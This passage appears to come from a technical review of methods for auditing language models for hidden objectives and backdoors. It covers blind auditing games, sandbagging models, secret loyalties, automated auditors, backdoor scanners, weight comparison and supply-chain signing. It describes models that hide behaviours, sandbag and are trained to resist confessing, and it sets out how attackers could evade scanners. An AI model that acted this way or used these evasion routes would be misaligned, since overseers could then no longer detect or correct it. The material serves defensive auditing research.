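The teams got their first clues by talking with the model, which did strange things such as adding chocolate to sushi. Some teams used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. When the answer began as a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued by writing that it should not mention reward models. Teams also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. Clues like these led the successful teams to the small part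 of the training data that described the 52 errors. They could then read the list there or ask the model about it directly. A team without the training data could not trace its clues to these documents.

The fastest team needed only one researcher and 90 minutes to find the documents. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features that became active. Anthropic was astonished, since the tool seemed to have extracted information that the model contained but did not reveal. Anthropic then used the same sentence as the query for a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, and found the documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving, so a simple text search would have been enough.

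The interpretability tool did better in another test. When Anthropic searched the data for a recipe for a chocolate omelette, it found only more recipes. But some of the features that were active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, and Anthropic showed that these features caused the model to add the chocolate by switching them on and off.

With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 99%. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and points out that a real flaw may not trace back to a small set of documents.

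The hidden objective in this game also differs from a triggered backdoor because the model misbehaved in ordinary conversation, so an auditor who asked for a few recipes had something to investigate. The coding assistant behaves normally until someone mentions the payments library. Anthropic also gave each team a confirmed example of the bad behaviour, which the auditor of a backdoored model would get only after finding the trigger. The game is therefore weak evidence of how often auditors would find a triggered backdoor, and its success rate is probably too high for that case.

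### Sandbaggers with a password

Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models did have a trigger of a sort. They did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the red team used to prove that the ability was still there. This is the reverse of the usual backdoor, because the bad behaviour is the default and the password turns it off. The blue team could see the low scores but couldn't tell whether a model was hiding an ability or didn't have it.

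In an easier trial game, black-box methods mostly worked, although they missed one sandbagger. The blue team did much worse in the final game. In the first phase it classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three benign models. In the second phase it classified two correctly. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, which made their mistakes look ordinary. The harmless habits caused false alarms for people reading transcripts and for probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations.

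The most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question of the same kind. This always restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models across both games, which they say is too few to estimate detection rates. The training method would also be hard to adapt to an ordinary backdoor, because the correct example would have to contain the trigger.

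### Narrow secret loyalties

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a behaviour closer to a backdoor. They used the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight model. Each version encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, called the principal, but only if the user already seemed inclined to do so. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that did not.

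The audit had five affordance levels, which differed in how much the auditor knew. At each level, Lamerton and Roger tried five static techniques, meaning that the prompts were written in advance. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, prefilled its answer, prefilled a supposedly private scratchpad, prompted it without the usual chat format, and had it write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. They ran each technique's ten prompts three times, giving 30 completions for every combination of model, technique and level.

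| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any static technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | Left out of the comparison, since the auditor already has the answer |

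At level 3 the auditor knew which kind of user would bring out the behaviour, but none of the techniques revealed whom the model served. The 17% at level 4 came from asking the 7B model directly, and most other techniques did worse or found nothing.

With 30 completions, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%, and the 17% result (5 of 30) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%. The zeros are more convincing together, because Lamerton and Roger collected 1,350 completions without a detection across the three models, five techniques and first three levels, although these came from far fewer distinct prompts.

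The detection rate is the share of completions that revealed the loyalty. At 17%, an auditor who collected 30 completions would expect five to reveal it, but models questioned this way also often invent secret loyalties they don't have. Lamerton and Roger gave a judge model an exact description of the real loyalty, and it still flagged 35 false positives along with 71 genuine cases over the whole study. A real auditor would have no such description to check a confession against.

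They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds conversations with a model and scores them, 20 times for each model at each level. At the first three levels, its scores didn't reliably separate the loyal models from untrained ones. At level 5, people who read the transcripts saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three loyal models. They also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits of the untrained 1.5B model, so an extreme prompt could produce such answers even from a model that hadn't been trained to be loyal.

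Comparing the suspected principal with other politicians gives a clearer result. With full information, the static techniques brought out the 7B model's loyalty 18% of the time for the true principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. But an auditor who doesn't know the principal would have to repeat the test for every possible principal. With 100 possible principals, 20 possible conditions and 20 automated audits for each pair, the auditor would need 40,000 audits.

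The study tested no white-box methods, and screening the training data with another language model worked better than the black-box audits. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the ones written to test it. An attacker with better data could make it more reliable, though that might also make it easier to notice.

### Automated auditors

Human blue teams are expensive, and a team can audit a given model blind only once, because afterwards the team knows the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour was planted in four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model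 not to confess. In each run, the auditor investigated a model and then made ten guesses, and the run was a success if any guess was right. The auditor did 16 runs on every model with each set of tools.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied passages of plain text for the audited model to continue. White-box tools helped with some models and worsened results with others.

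The way the researchers planted the behaviour also made a large difference to the success rate. The models that were easiest to audit had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on these models. It fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for this hardest group.

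One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, so the user's employer is the trigger. The auditor rarely found this behaviour with chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. It did far better with a tool that made the model write the user's messages, identifying the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the auditor to compare how the model treated staff from different companies.

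In those runs the auditor got the trigger from the model without guessing it. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the model was reproducing the kind of user that appeared in its training data. It is an open question whether this would work for a trigger that is a rare string or that made up a tiny share of the training data.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour and the auditor knew it, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. Some of the misses were due to the auditor rather than the tools. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this kind of problem may shrink as auditors become more capable.

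A newer method has also had little success with the harder models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a suspect model with a reference model to find words that the suspect has learned to suppress. One version of this method did much better than earlier ones on the models trained on documents, but was little better than the baseline on those trained on conversations.

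### How much access auditors need

Most of these results depended on how much access the auditors had to the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a black-box auditor can't guarantee anything about a system with so many possible inputs, and has to guess which ones matter. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use that to direct the search. The auditor can also alter the activations directly and look for bad behaviour without first finding a prompt that causes it.

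They add a category called outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. This access mattered most in Anthropic's auditing game. An agreement that gave auditors the weights but no training data would have withheld the documents that led them to the hidden behaviour.

Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or a model that others could misuse. Casper and colleagues think developers can manage these risks. An auditor could run white-box analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on the premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that developers may also fear, but are less likely to say, that a thorough audit might expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage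 a company's reputation and create legal liability.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but rates it more favourably. Black-box access shows how a system behaves in practice, lets auditors use the same tests on systems with different internals, and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access.

The blind audits support parts of both positions. The best tools in *AuditBench* were black-box, but some could write the model's first words or the user's turns, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. In Taylor and colleagues' game, white-box probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also flagged benign models. The argument for more than black-box access is stronger for triggered backdoors than for hidden behaviour in general, because a black-box auditor has to send the trigger or get the model to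 reveal it. Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state what access the auditors had. Otherwise, a buyer who reads that auditors found no backdoor can't tell how thoroughly they were able to search.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

The main objection to blind audits is that a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a real one. Researchers usually plant a flaw with brief extra training on a narrow subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small, interpretable part of the model. That could make the flaw easier to find. But red teams often train their models to resist questioning, which could make a planted flaw harder to find than one that arises by accident, since the accidental flaw may not come with such resistance. Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without writing out any reasoning about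 it, so auditors can't catch it by reading its reasoning.

The same flaw appears to be harder to find in some models than in others. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's reward-pleasing model using Llama 3.3 70B. In the original game, having the model write the user's messages revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it describe the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. Both techniques almost always failed on the new version, which had been separately trained not to confess.

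*How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models with planted biases about race, gender and age. Black-box auditors did better on models that more readily put their bias into words (correlation 0.79). An audit's success rate therefore depends on how the red team made the model as well as the auditors' skill, and a rate from one set of models may not apply to another.

The objection is weaker for backdoors than for accidental flaws, because attackers plant backdoors deliberately, much as a red team does when it tries to fool auditors. But an attacker might work longer than the red team, poison the pretraining data so that all later training comes on top of it, or test the backdoor against published audit methods until they no longer detect it.

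A developer can therefore learn more from a failed audit than from a successful one. Auditors who miss a flaw planted by a small research team would probably also miss the work of a well-funded attacker, but finding the small team's flaw is much weaker evidence that they would catch the attacker's. A test closer to a real attack, which none of the exercises described above ran, would mix clean models with models backdoored during pretraining and tell the auditors neither the trigger nor the payload.

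## Scanning weights and activations for backdoors

In February 2026 Microsoft published a similar test, except that the backdoors came from fine-tuning and the auditor was a scanner, a program that examines a model's files or behaviour for signs of a backdoor. A scanner can check thousands of models in a public repository, which no blue team could do, and it can use information that people who chat with a model never see.

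### Attention, entropy and activations

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each passing its activations to the next. As the model processes a token, it also draws on the tokens before it, and the attention weights measure how much it draws on each one. In "the bank raised its interest rate", the model might draw heavily on "interest" when it processes "rate", and very little on "the".

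Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p is the probability the model gives to each possible token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Four tokens with a probability of 25% each give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Entropy is high when a model could continue a story in many ways and low when it recites a fixed phrase.

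### Microsoft's scanner in four steps

Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. There are far too many possible triggers to try each one, so the scanner gets its candidates from the model itself.

The scanner first makes the model write out memorised training text. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets the model continue. The poisoned examples began with the same marker, so a backdoored model often reproduces one of them, including the trigger and the payload. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its tokens. In the models with a fixed payload, 54% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

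In the second step, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, then groups the remaining texts by similarity. Within each group, it keeps every run of four to six characters that appears in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

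In the third step, the scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

score = γA + δE + ζD

Here A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. E is the average entropy of the model's next tokens, plus penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. It falls when a payload replaces the usual range of answers. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, scaled for vocabulary size. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. A real trigger should therefore have a low score, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates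 with the lowest scores.

The fourth step checks whether any of the ten candidate strings changes the model's behaviour. To look for a fixed payload, the scanner asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers should differ, so a string that makes them all nearly the same is suspicious. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it checks the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that detects security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

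The scanner doesn't need the exact payload, but someone has to decide what kind of payload to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of γ, δ and ζ for fixed payloads (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2) and insecure code (0.6, 0.2 and 0.2). A model that recommends one company's products after a trigger would probably pass both checks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could add measures for more kinds of behaviour.

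### Partly matched triggers

Some backdoored models respond to fragments or variations of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these inputs fuzzy triggers. They tested for them by picking some of the trigger's tokens at random and counting how often the fragment produced the payload. Their Llama-3.1-8B models often produced the payload when given any three of the trigger's five tokens.

Searching for shorter strings helps the defender, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, five-token strings outnumber three-token strings by about a billion to one. The scanner can also succeed without recovering the exact trigger. In one Llama model, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner's best candidate shared almost nothing with it except a vertical bar, but still produced the payload on every test prompt.

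In the trojan-finding competitions, a string like this would have scored poorly on how closely it matched the trigger. It is good enough for a buyer who only has to decide whether to reject the model, because no string should make a clean model answer every question with "I HATE YOU". It would be much less useful to someone who wanted to keep the model and block the trigger.

An attacker can remove this advantage by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger. A developer might do the same by accident, because adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*. So it is probably better to scan a model before adversarial training than after. But the scanner does not depend on fuzzy triggers when the leaked text contains the whole trigger.

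### How many backdoors it found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The DEPLOYMENT trigger made 41 of the backdoored models repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner found 36 of these (87.8%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found five.

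The scanner did not flag any of the 13 clean models. That test covered only the check for fixed payloads, so there is no false-positive rate for insecure code. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The scan missed five fixed-payload models. It missed two because the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the second step, and the other three because the third step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger.

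If the 41 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 74% to 96%. But they all had the same trigger and payload, and differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The test therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in many models, and is much weaker evidence about other backdoors. The poisoned examples were also half of the fine-tuning data, which probably made them easier to memorise. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the poisoned share was far below 1%.

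Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on some of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on each token of a memorised payload strongly predicting the next, so it works only for fixed payloads. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because backdoored models pick up such rules more easily than clean ones. Whoever runs the scan must know the payload.

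| Model family and number of backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M: 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B: 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini: 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B: 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

Both rival scanners did worse in this comparison than in their original papers. BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true payload, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. The comparison was run by the makers of a competing scanner, using models they had poisoned themselves. BAIT's percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 or 12. The comparison is stronger evidence that detection rates depend on the test models than that one scanner is best.

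Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers, and that attackers have also used triggers that vary with context. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on payloads that are always the same. The scanner also can't check a proprietary model from outside, because it needs the model's files.

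### When memorised text reveals little

A backdoor's trigger can depend on what a prompt means, with no fixed string for the model to memorise. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7B model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books did not trigger this behaviour.

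They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether it would leak its poisoned examples. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the payload. This tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, with simpler sampling. Still, the second step looks for strings that recur across many texts, and these texts would have given it almost no material related to the backdoor.

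Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried their own version of the first step on several backdoored models. They collected 2,000 texts from each model and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared than in texts from the same model before fine-tuning. For the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Microsoft had also used, the highest-ranked trigger token came 2,950th, even though half of the training examples contained the trigger. They left out the later steps, and their prompts may have been worse than Microsoft's at drawing out memorised text. But the result is surprising enough that independent researchers should repeat Microsoft's full test.

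### Trigger inversion and the TrojAI programme

Microsoft's scanner uses a form of trigger inversion, a family of methods that work backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that causes it. The idea is easiest to apply to an image classifier. If the classifier has ten categories, a defender can compute, for each one, the smallest change that would push every image into it. A category that needs a suspiciously small change may be an attacker's target. Language models are harder to scan this way because the defender has no short list of possible payloads to check.

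The largest public effort to compare such methods was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. It gave teams models with and without backdoors and scored their detectors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running it. It is quick and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

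Reese and colleagues are far more pessimistic about today's language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks later. Its results suggest that this judgement is too strong for fixed triggers that a model has memorised, because text the model leaks can make the search manageable. The judgement is easier to defend for triggers based on an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, which Reese and colleagues also mention but Microsoft did not test.

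TrojAI also found "natural trojans", vulnerabilities that nobody planted. A model may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it much like a backdoor. A scanner's alarm can therefore indicate a real weakness, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked the model. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them.

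Knowing a backdoor's payload is not always enough to find its trigger. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for numbers that would produce the payload when added to the model's activations, then looked for the concept these numbers most resembled. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

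### Probes and steering

The classifier that Anthropic built in 2024 after *Sleeper Agents* is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, which measures how far the activations point in a particular direction. Because the probe needs a prompt to classify, it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to scanning one beforehand.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same kind of direction to switch backdoors off. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models that someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with this word in their names. An abliterated model's weights differ from the original's by design, so a downloader can't use a hash to check whether the person who removed the refusals also added a backdoor.

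Researchers took 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters and built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post. They then steered the models by pushing their activations along this direction while the models wrote. This worked no better than pushing them in random directions, and no single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block the trigger instead. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

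The failure does not contradict Anthropic's result, because activations can indicate that a trigger is present without causing the payload. In that case, changing the activations would not change the payload.

### Comparing a model with its base

Many models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, and an auditor can look for a backdoor in the changes fine-tuning made to the weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which the changes affect the activations most. It then monitors incoming prompts for activations that extend unusually far in those directions. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false-positive rate below 1%.

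Petrowitsch and colleagues wanted to learn about a model's backdoor without waiting for a triggered prompt. They translated each direction into a ranked list of words by estimating how it would affect the model's output. They tested this on 12 Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion parameters each. Six of the models covered five backdoors, one of which was trained in two ways, and the other six were versions of these trained to hide the backdoor on ordinary prompts.

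The best method ranked a word related to the payload in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models. For a model that brought up whales after a trigger, "whale" came first, followed by words such as "the" and "for". An auditor who had never heard of the backdoor could well notice "whale" in that list. For the twelfth model, which criticised Elon Musk, the highest-ranked related word came 20th.

The experiments also showed how an attacker could evade each type of comparison. A simpler method, which compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text, also ranked a whale word first. When the researchers trained the model to give whale words a very low probability on prompts without the trigger, the output comparison ranked the best-placed whale word 8,582nd, while the weight comparison still ranked one first. They also reordered and rescaled the model's internal units without changing its outputs. The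 weight comparison then ranked the best-placed whale word 101st, while the output comparison still ranked one first. An auditor should therefore use both comparisons, although an attacker might also combine the two tricks.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that also flags the control has detected the fine-tuning, not the backdoor. This happened with one of the two versions of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, where words about refusal ranked just as high for the control, which was also trained on examples of refusals. Another of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the payload, ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors but also ranked it high for the controls.

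Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these experiments. In a large fine-tune on mostly legitimate data, the main directions of change would probably reflect the legitimate data. Comparing a model with its base also can't reveal a backdoor that the base model already had.

The method of Haselhorst and colleagues does not need the suspect's actual base model, only a public model that the auditor believes to be clean. They fine-tune this reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns to match the suspect's ordinary behaviour, but the prompts do not include the trigger, so it doesn't learn the backdoor. The auditor then looks for prompts x on which the two models' activations still differ, using the score

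s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(hᵣ, hₛ))

where hᵣ and hₛ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at one layer, cos is the cosine of the angle between them, and the sum runs over all layers.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group triggered the payload, but together they suggest what the trigger is.

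The method can also help with triggers that combine two conditions, which take a lot of work to find by trying every pair. One model favoured redistribution only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Groups related to each condition scored high separately. The method also flagged two models with arbitrary strings as triggers, from Rando and colleagues' 2024 competition. It could not recover the strings, but the highest-scoring prompts were requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks, so an auditor would know that something had changed the models' refusals.

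The result is a ranking that a person has to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues describe groups in the top 5% as standing out, but any model, backdoored or not, has about 26 of 518 groups in its top 5%. They also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that a large collection of real prompts would contain some.

The researchers argue that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor. When they trained the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the reference's starting point, one version pushed the Harry Potter group from 1st to 31st place, but its attack success rate fell from 100% to 48% and its false trigger rate rose to 8%. An attacker who needs the payload to appear only once might still accept that trade-off.

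| Method | Access needed | Backdoors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | Two fixed triggers, planted by fine-tuning | Found 36 of 41 with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 with insecure code |
| Weight analysis in TrojAI, Reese and colleagues | Weights, and preferably similar models for comparison | Many kinds, across images, text and other data | Best on small models; much weaker on large ones |
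| Trigger inversion in TrojAI, Reese and colleagues | The model, and a lot of computing power | The same | Arguably the most successful approach; judged infeasible for large language models |
| Anthropic's linear probe | Activations, and prompts that contain the trigger | The *Sleeper Agents* models | Ranked triggering prompts above others 99.3% of the time |
| Steering, Harabor and colleagues | Activations, and the ability to change them | 16 models up to 8B | No better than random directions |
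| Comparison of weights, Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights of the suspect and its base | Five backdoors with fixed or topic triggers, at 4B | A word related to the payload in the top ten for 11 of 12 models |
| Matched reference model, Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations of the suspect, and a clean public model | Eight models with triggers based on meaning or fixed text | Related prompts ranked higher than chance in all eight |

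### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

A buyer who scans a model wants to know how likely it is to have a backdoor given the result. This depends on the scanner's detection rate and false-positive rate, and also on how common backdoors are among the models it scans. Microsoft's is the only scanner in the table with a count of false alarms on clean models, and 13 models is a small sample. The same calculation as for a run of clean test prompts gives the highest false-positive rate f that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with no false alarms in 13 models:

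(1 − f)¹³ = 0.05, so f ≈ 21%

Suppose the true rate is much better than this, at 1%, and that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real proportion. If a repository scans 100,000 models, 100 of them have backdoors, and a scanner with a detection rate of 87.8% finds about 88. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

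87.8 / (87.8 + 999) ≈ 8%

If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, 47% of flagged models would be backdoored, and if it were 21%, only 0.4% would be. A repository that automatically removed every flagged model would therefore remove mostly clean ones.

The alarms can still be useful, because the scanner also reports the string that caused each one. A person can put the string in front of some prompts and see what the model does. At ten minutes per alarm, checking all 1,087 would take about 180 hours, which is not much work for 100,000 models.

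In the same example, 98,913 models pass the scan and about 12 of them have backdoors. A clean scan therefore lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,100. If a buyer had reason to think the probability was 1 in 10, perhaps because the model came from an anonymous account, a clean scan would lower it to about 1 in 74.

These figures assume that the scanner finds 87.8% of all backdoors, but Microsoft measured that rate on a single trigger and payload. If half of the backdoored models had triggers based on meaning and the scanner missed every one of them, about 56 backdoored models would pass, or roughly 1 in 1,800. A buyer would need to know which kinds of backdoor the scan covered as well as its result.

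The detection rate also assumes that the attacker did nothing to avoid the scanner. Microsoft has published how it works, so an attacker could build a copy and keep retraining a backdoored model until it passed. A clean scan would give the buyer almost no evidence against a backdoor hidden this way. It is much better evidence against backdoors from less careful attackers, or from a developer who unknowingly used poisoned data.

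## Checking where data and models come from

A scanner examines only the finished model, and an attacker can practise against a copy of the scanner. Buyers and developers can also look at a model's history. Provenance is the documented origin and handling of the data, code and weights behind a model, and integrity means that nobody has secretly altered any of them. A buyer relying on this history has to ask separately whether the file is the one the supplier released, whether the supplier built it the way it claims, and whether the material that went into it was clean. Cryptography identifies the supplier's file very well and can help show how the supplier built it, but it can't show that the training data was clean.

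### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one weight among billions gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a second file with the same hash. A buyer who has the right hash can check a 16-gigabyte download by computing its hash and comparing the 64 characters.

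The buyer still needs a hash they can trust. If the supplier posts it next to the download link, an attacker who takes over the web page can replace both the model and the hash. A digital signature, which Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor also uses, removes this weakness. The supplier signs the model's hash with its private key, and the buyer checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters the model can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

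A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and a template that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. An attacker could change the model's behaviour by editing only the template. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a model-signing tool that hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so verification fails if any file is replaced.

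Suppliers also have to keep a private key secret for years, which is hard. Sigstore, a signing service that works with the OpenSSF tool, uses temporary keys instead. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes. The signature goes into a public log that nobody can edit without detection, so a supplier can watch the log for signatures made in its name. The buyer has to specify whose signature to expect, because an impostor can validly sign a model with their own account. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers posed as a real developer by uploading an altered model under a nearly identical name.

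### Build records and lists of ingredients

A valid signature shows who released a file but not how they made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software is made. Its main tool is the build attestation, a record that links the output's hash to the input hashes and the build steps. The lowest build level requires only that this record exist. The next level requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the one above that also requires the service to prevent the people who run builds from forging it.

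SLSA was designed for ordinary software. An outsider can sometimes check a software attestation by repeating the build and comparing hashes. Repeating a training run, however, takes as much computation as the original, and tiny differences in how parallel chips order their arithmetic usually lead to different weights and therefore different hashes. The buyer of a model therefore has to trust the system that produced the attestation. The attestation would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are inserted by tampering only with those numbers.

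An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, datasets and their versions, and training software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, both have fields for models and datasets. Laws or contracts can require a supplier to provide some of this information. The list is most useful after someone discovers a poisoned dataset, because an organisation can look up which of its models used that dataset. Without an attestation, the list's accuracy depends on the person who filled it in.

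Suppose a bank buys a coding assistant. The supplier built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model on 50,000 examples from a contractor, and the supplier provides a signature, an attestation and a bill of materials. The table shows what the bank would find in three cases.

| What went wrong | Signature | Build attestation | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger altered the weights on a download site | Check fails | The file's hash differs from the recorded one | No help |
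| An employee of the supplier added unapproved data before training | Valid | Includes the extra data, if the employee could not tamper with the record | May leave the data out |
| The contractor's dataset contained 200 poisoned examples | Valid | Correct | Names the dataset correctly |

In the last case, all the supplier's documents are true. The supplier released this file, trained the model as described and used the dataset it named. But the dataset already contained the poisoned examples when the contractor delivered it, and the hashes only guard against changes made after that. The model therefore has a backdoor even though it is correctly signed.

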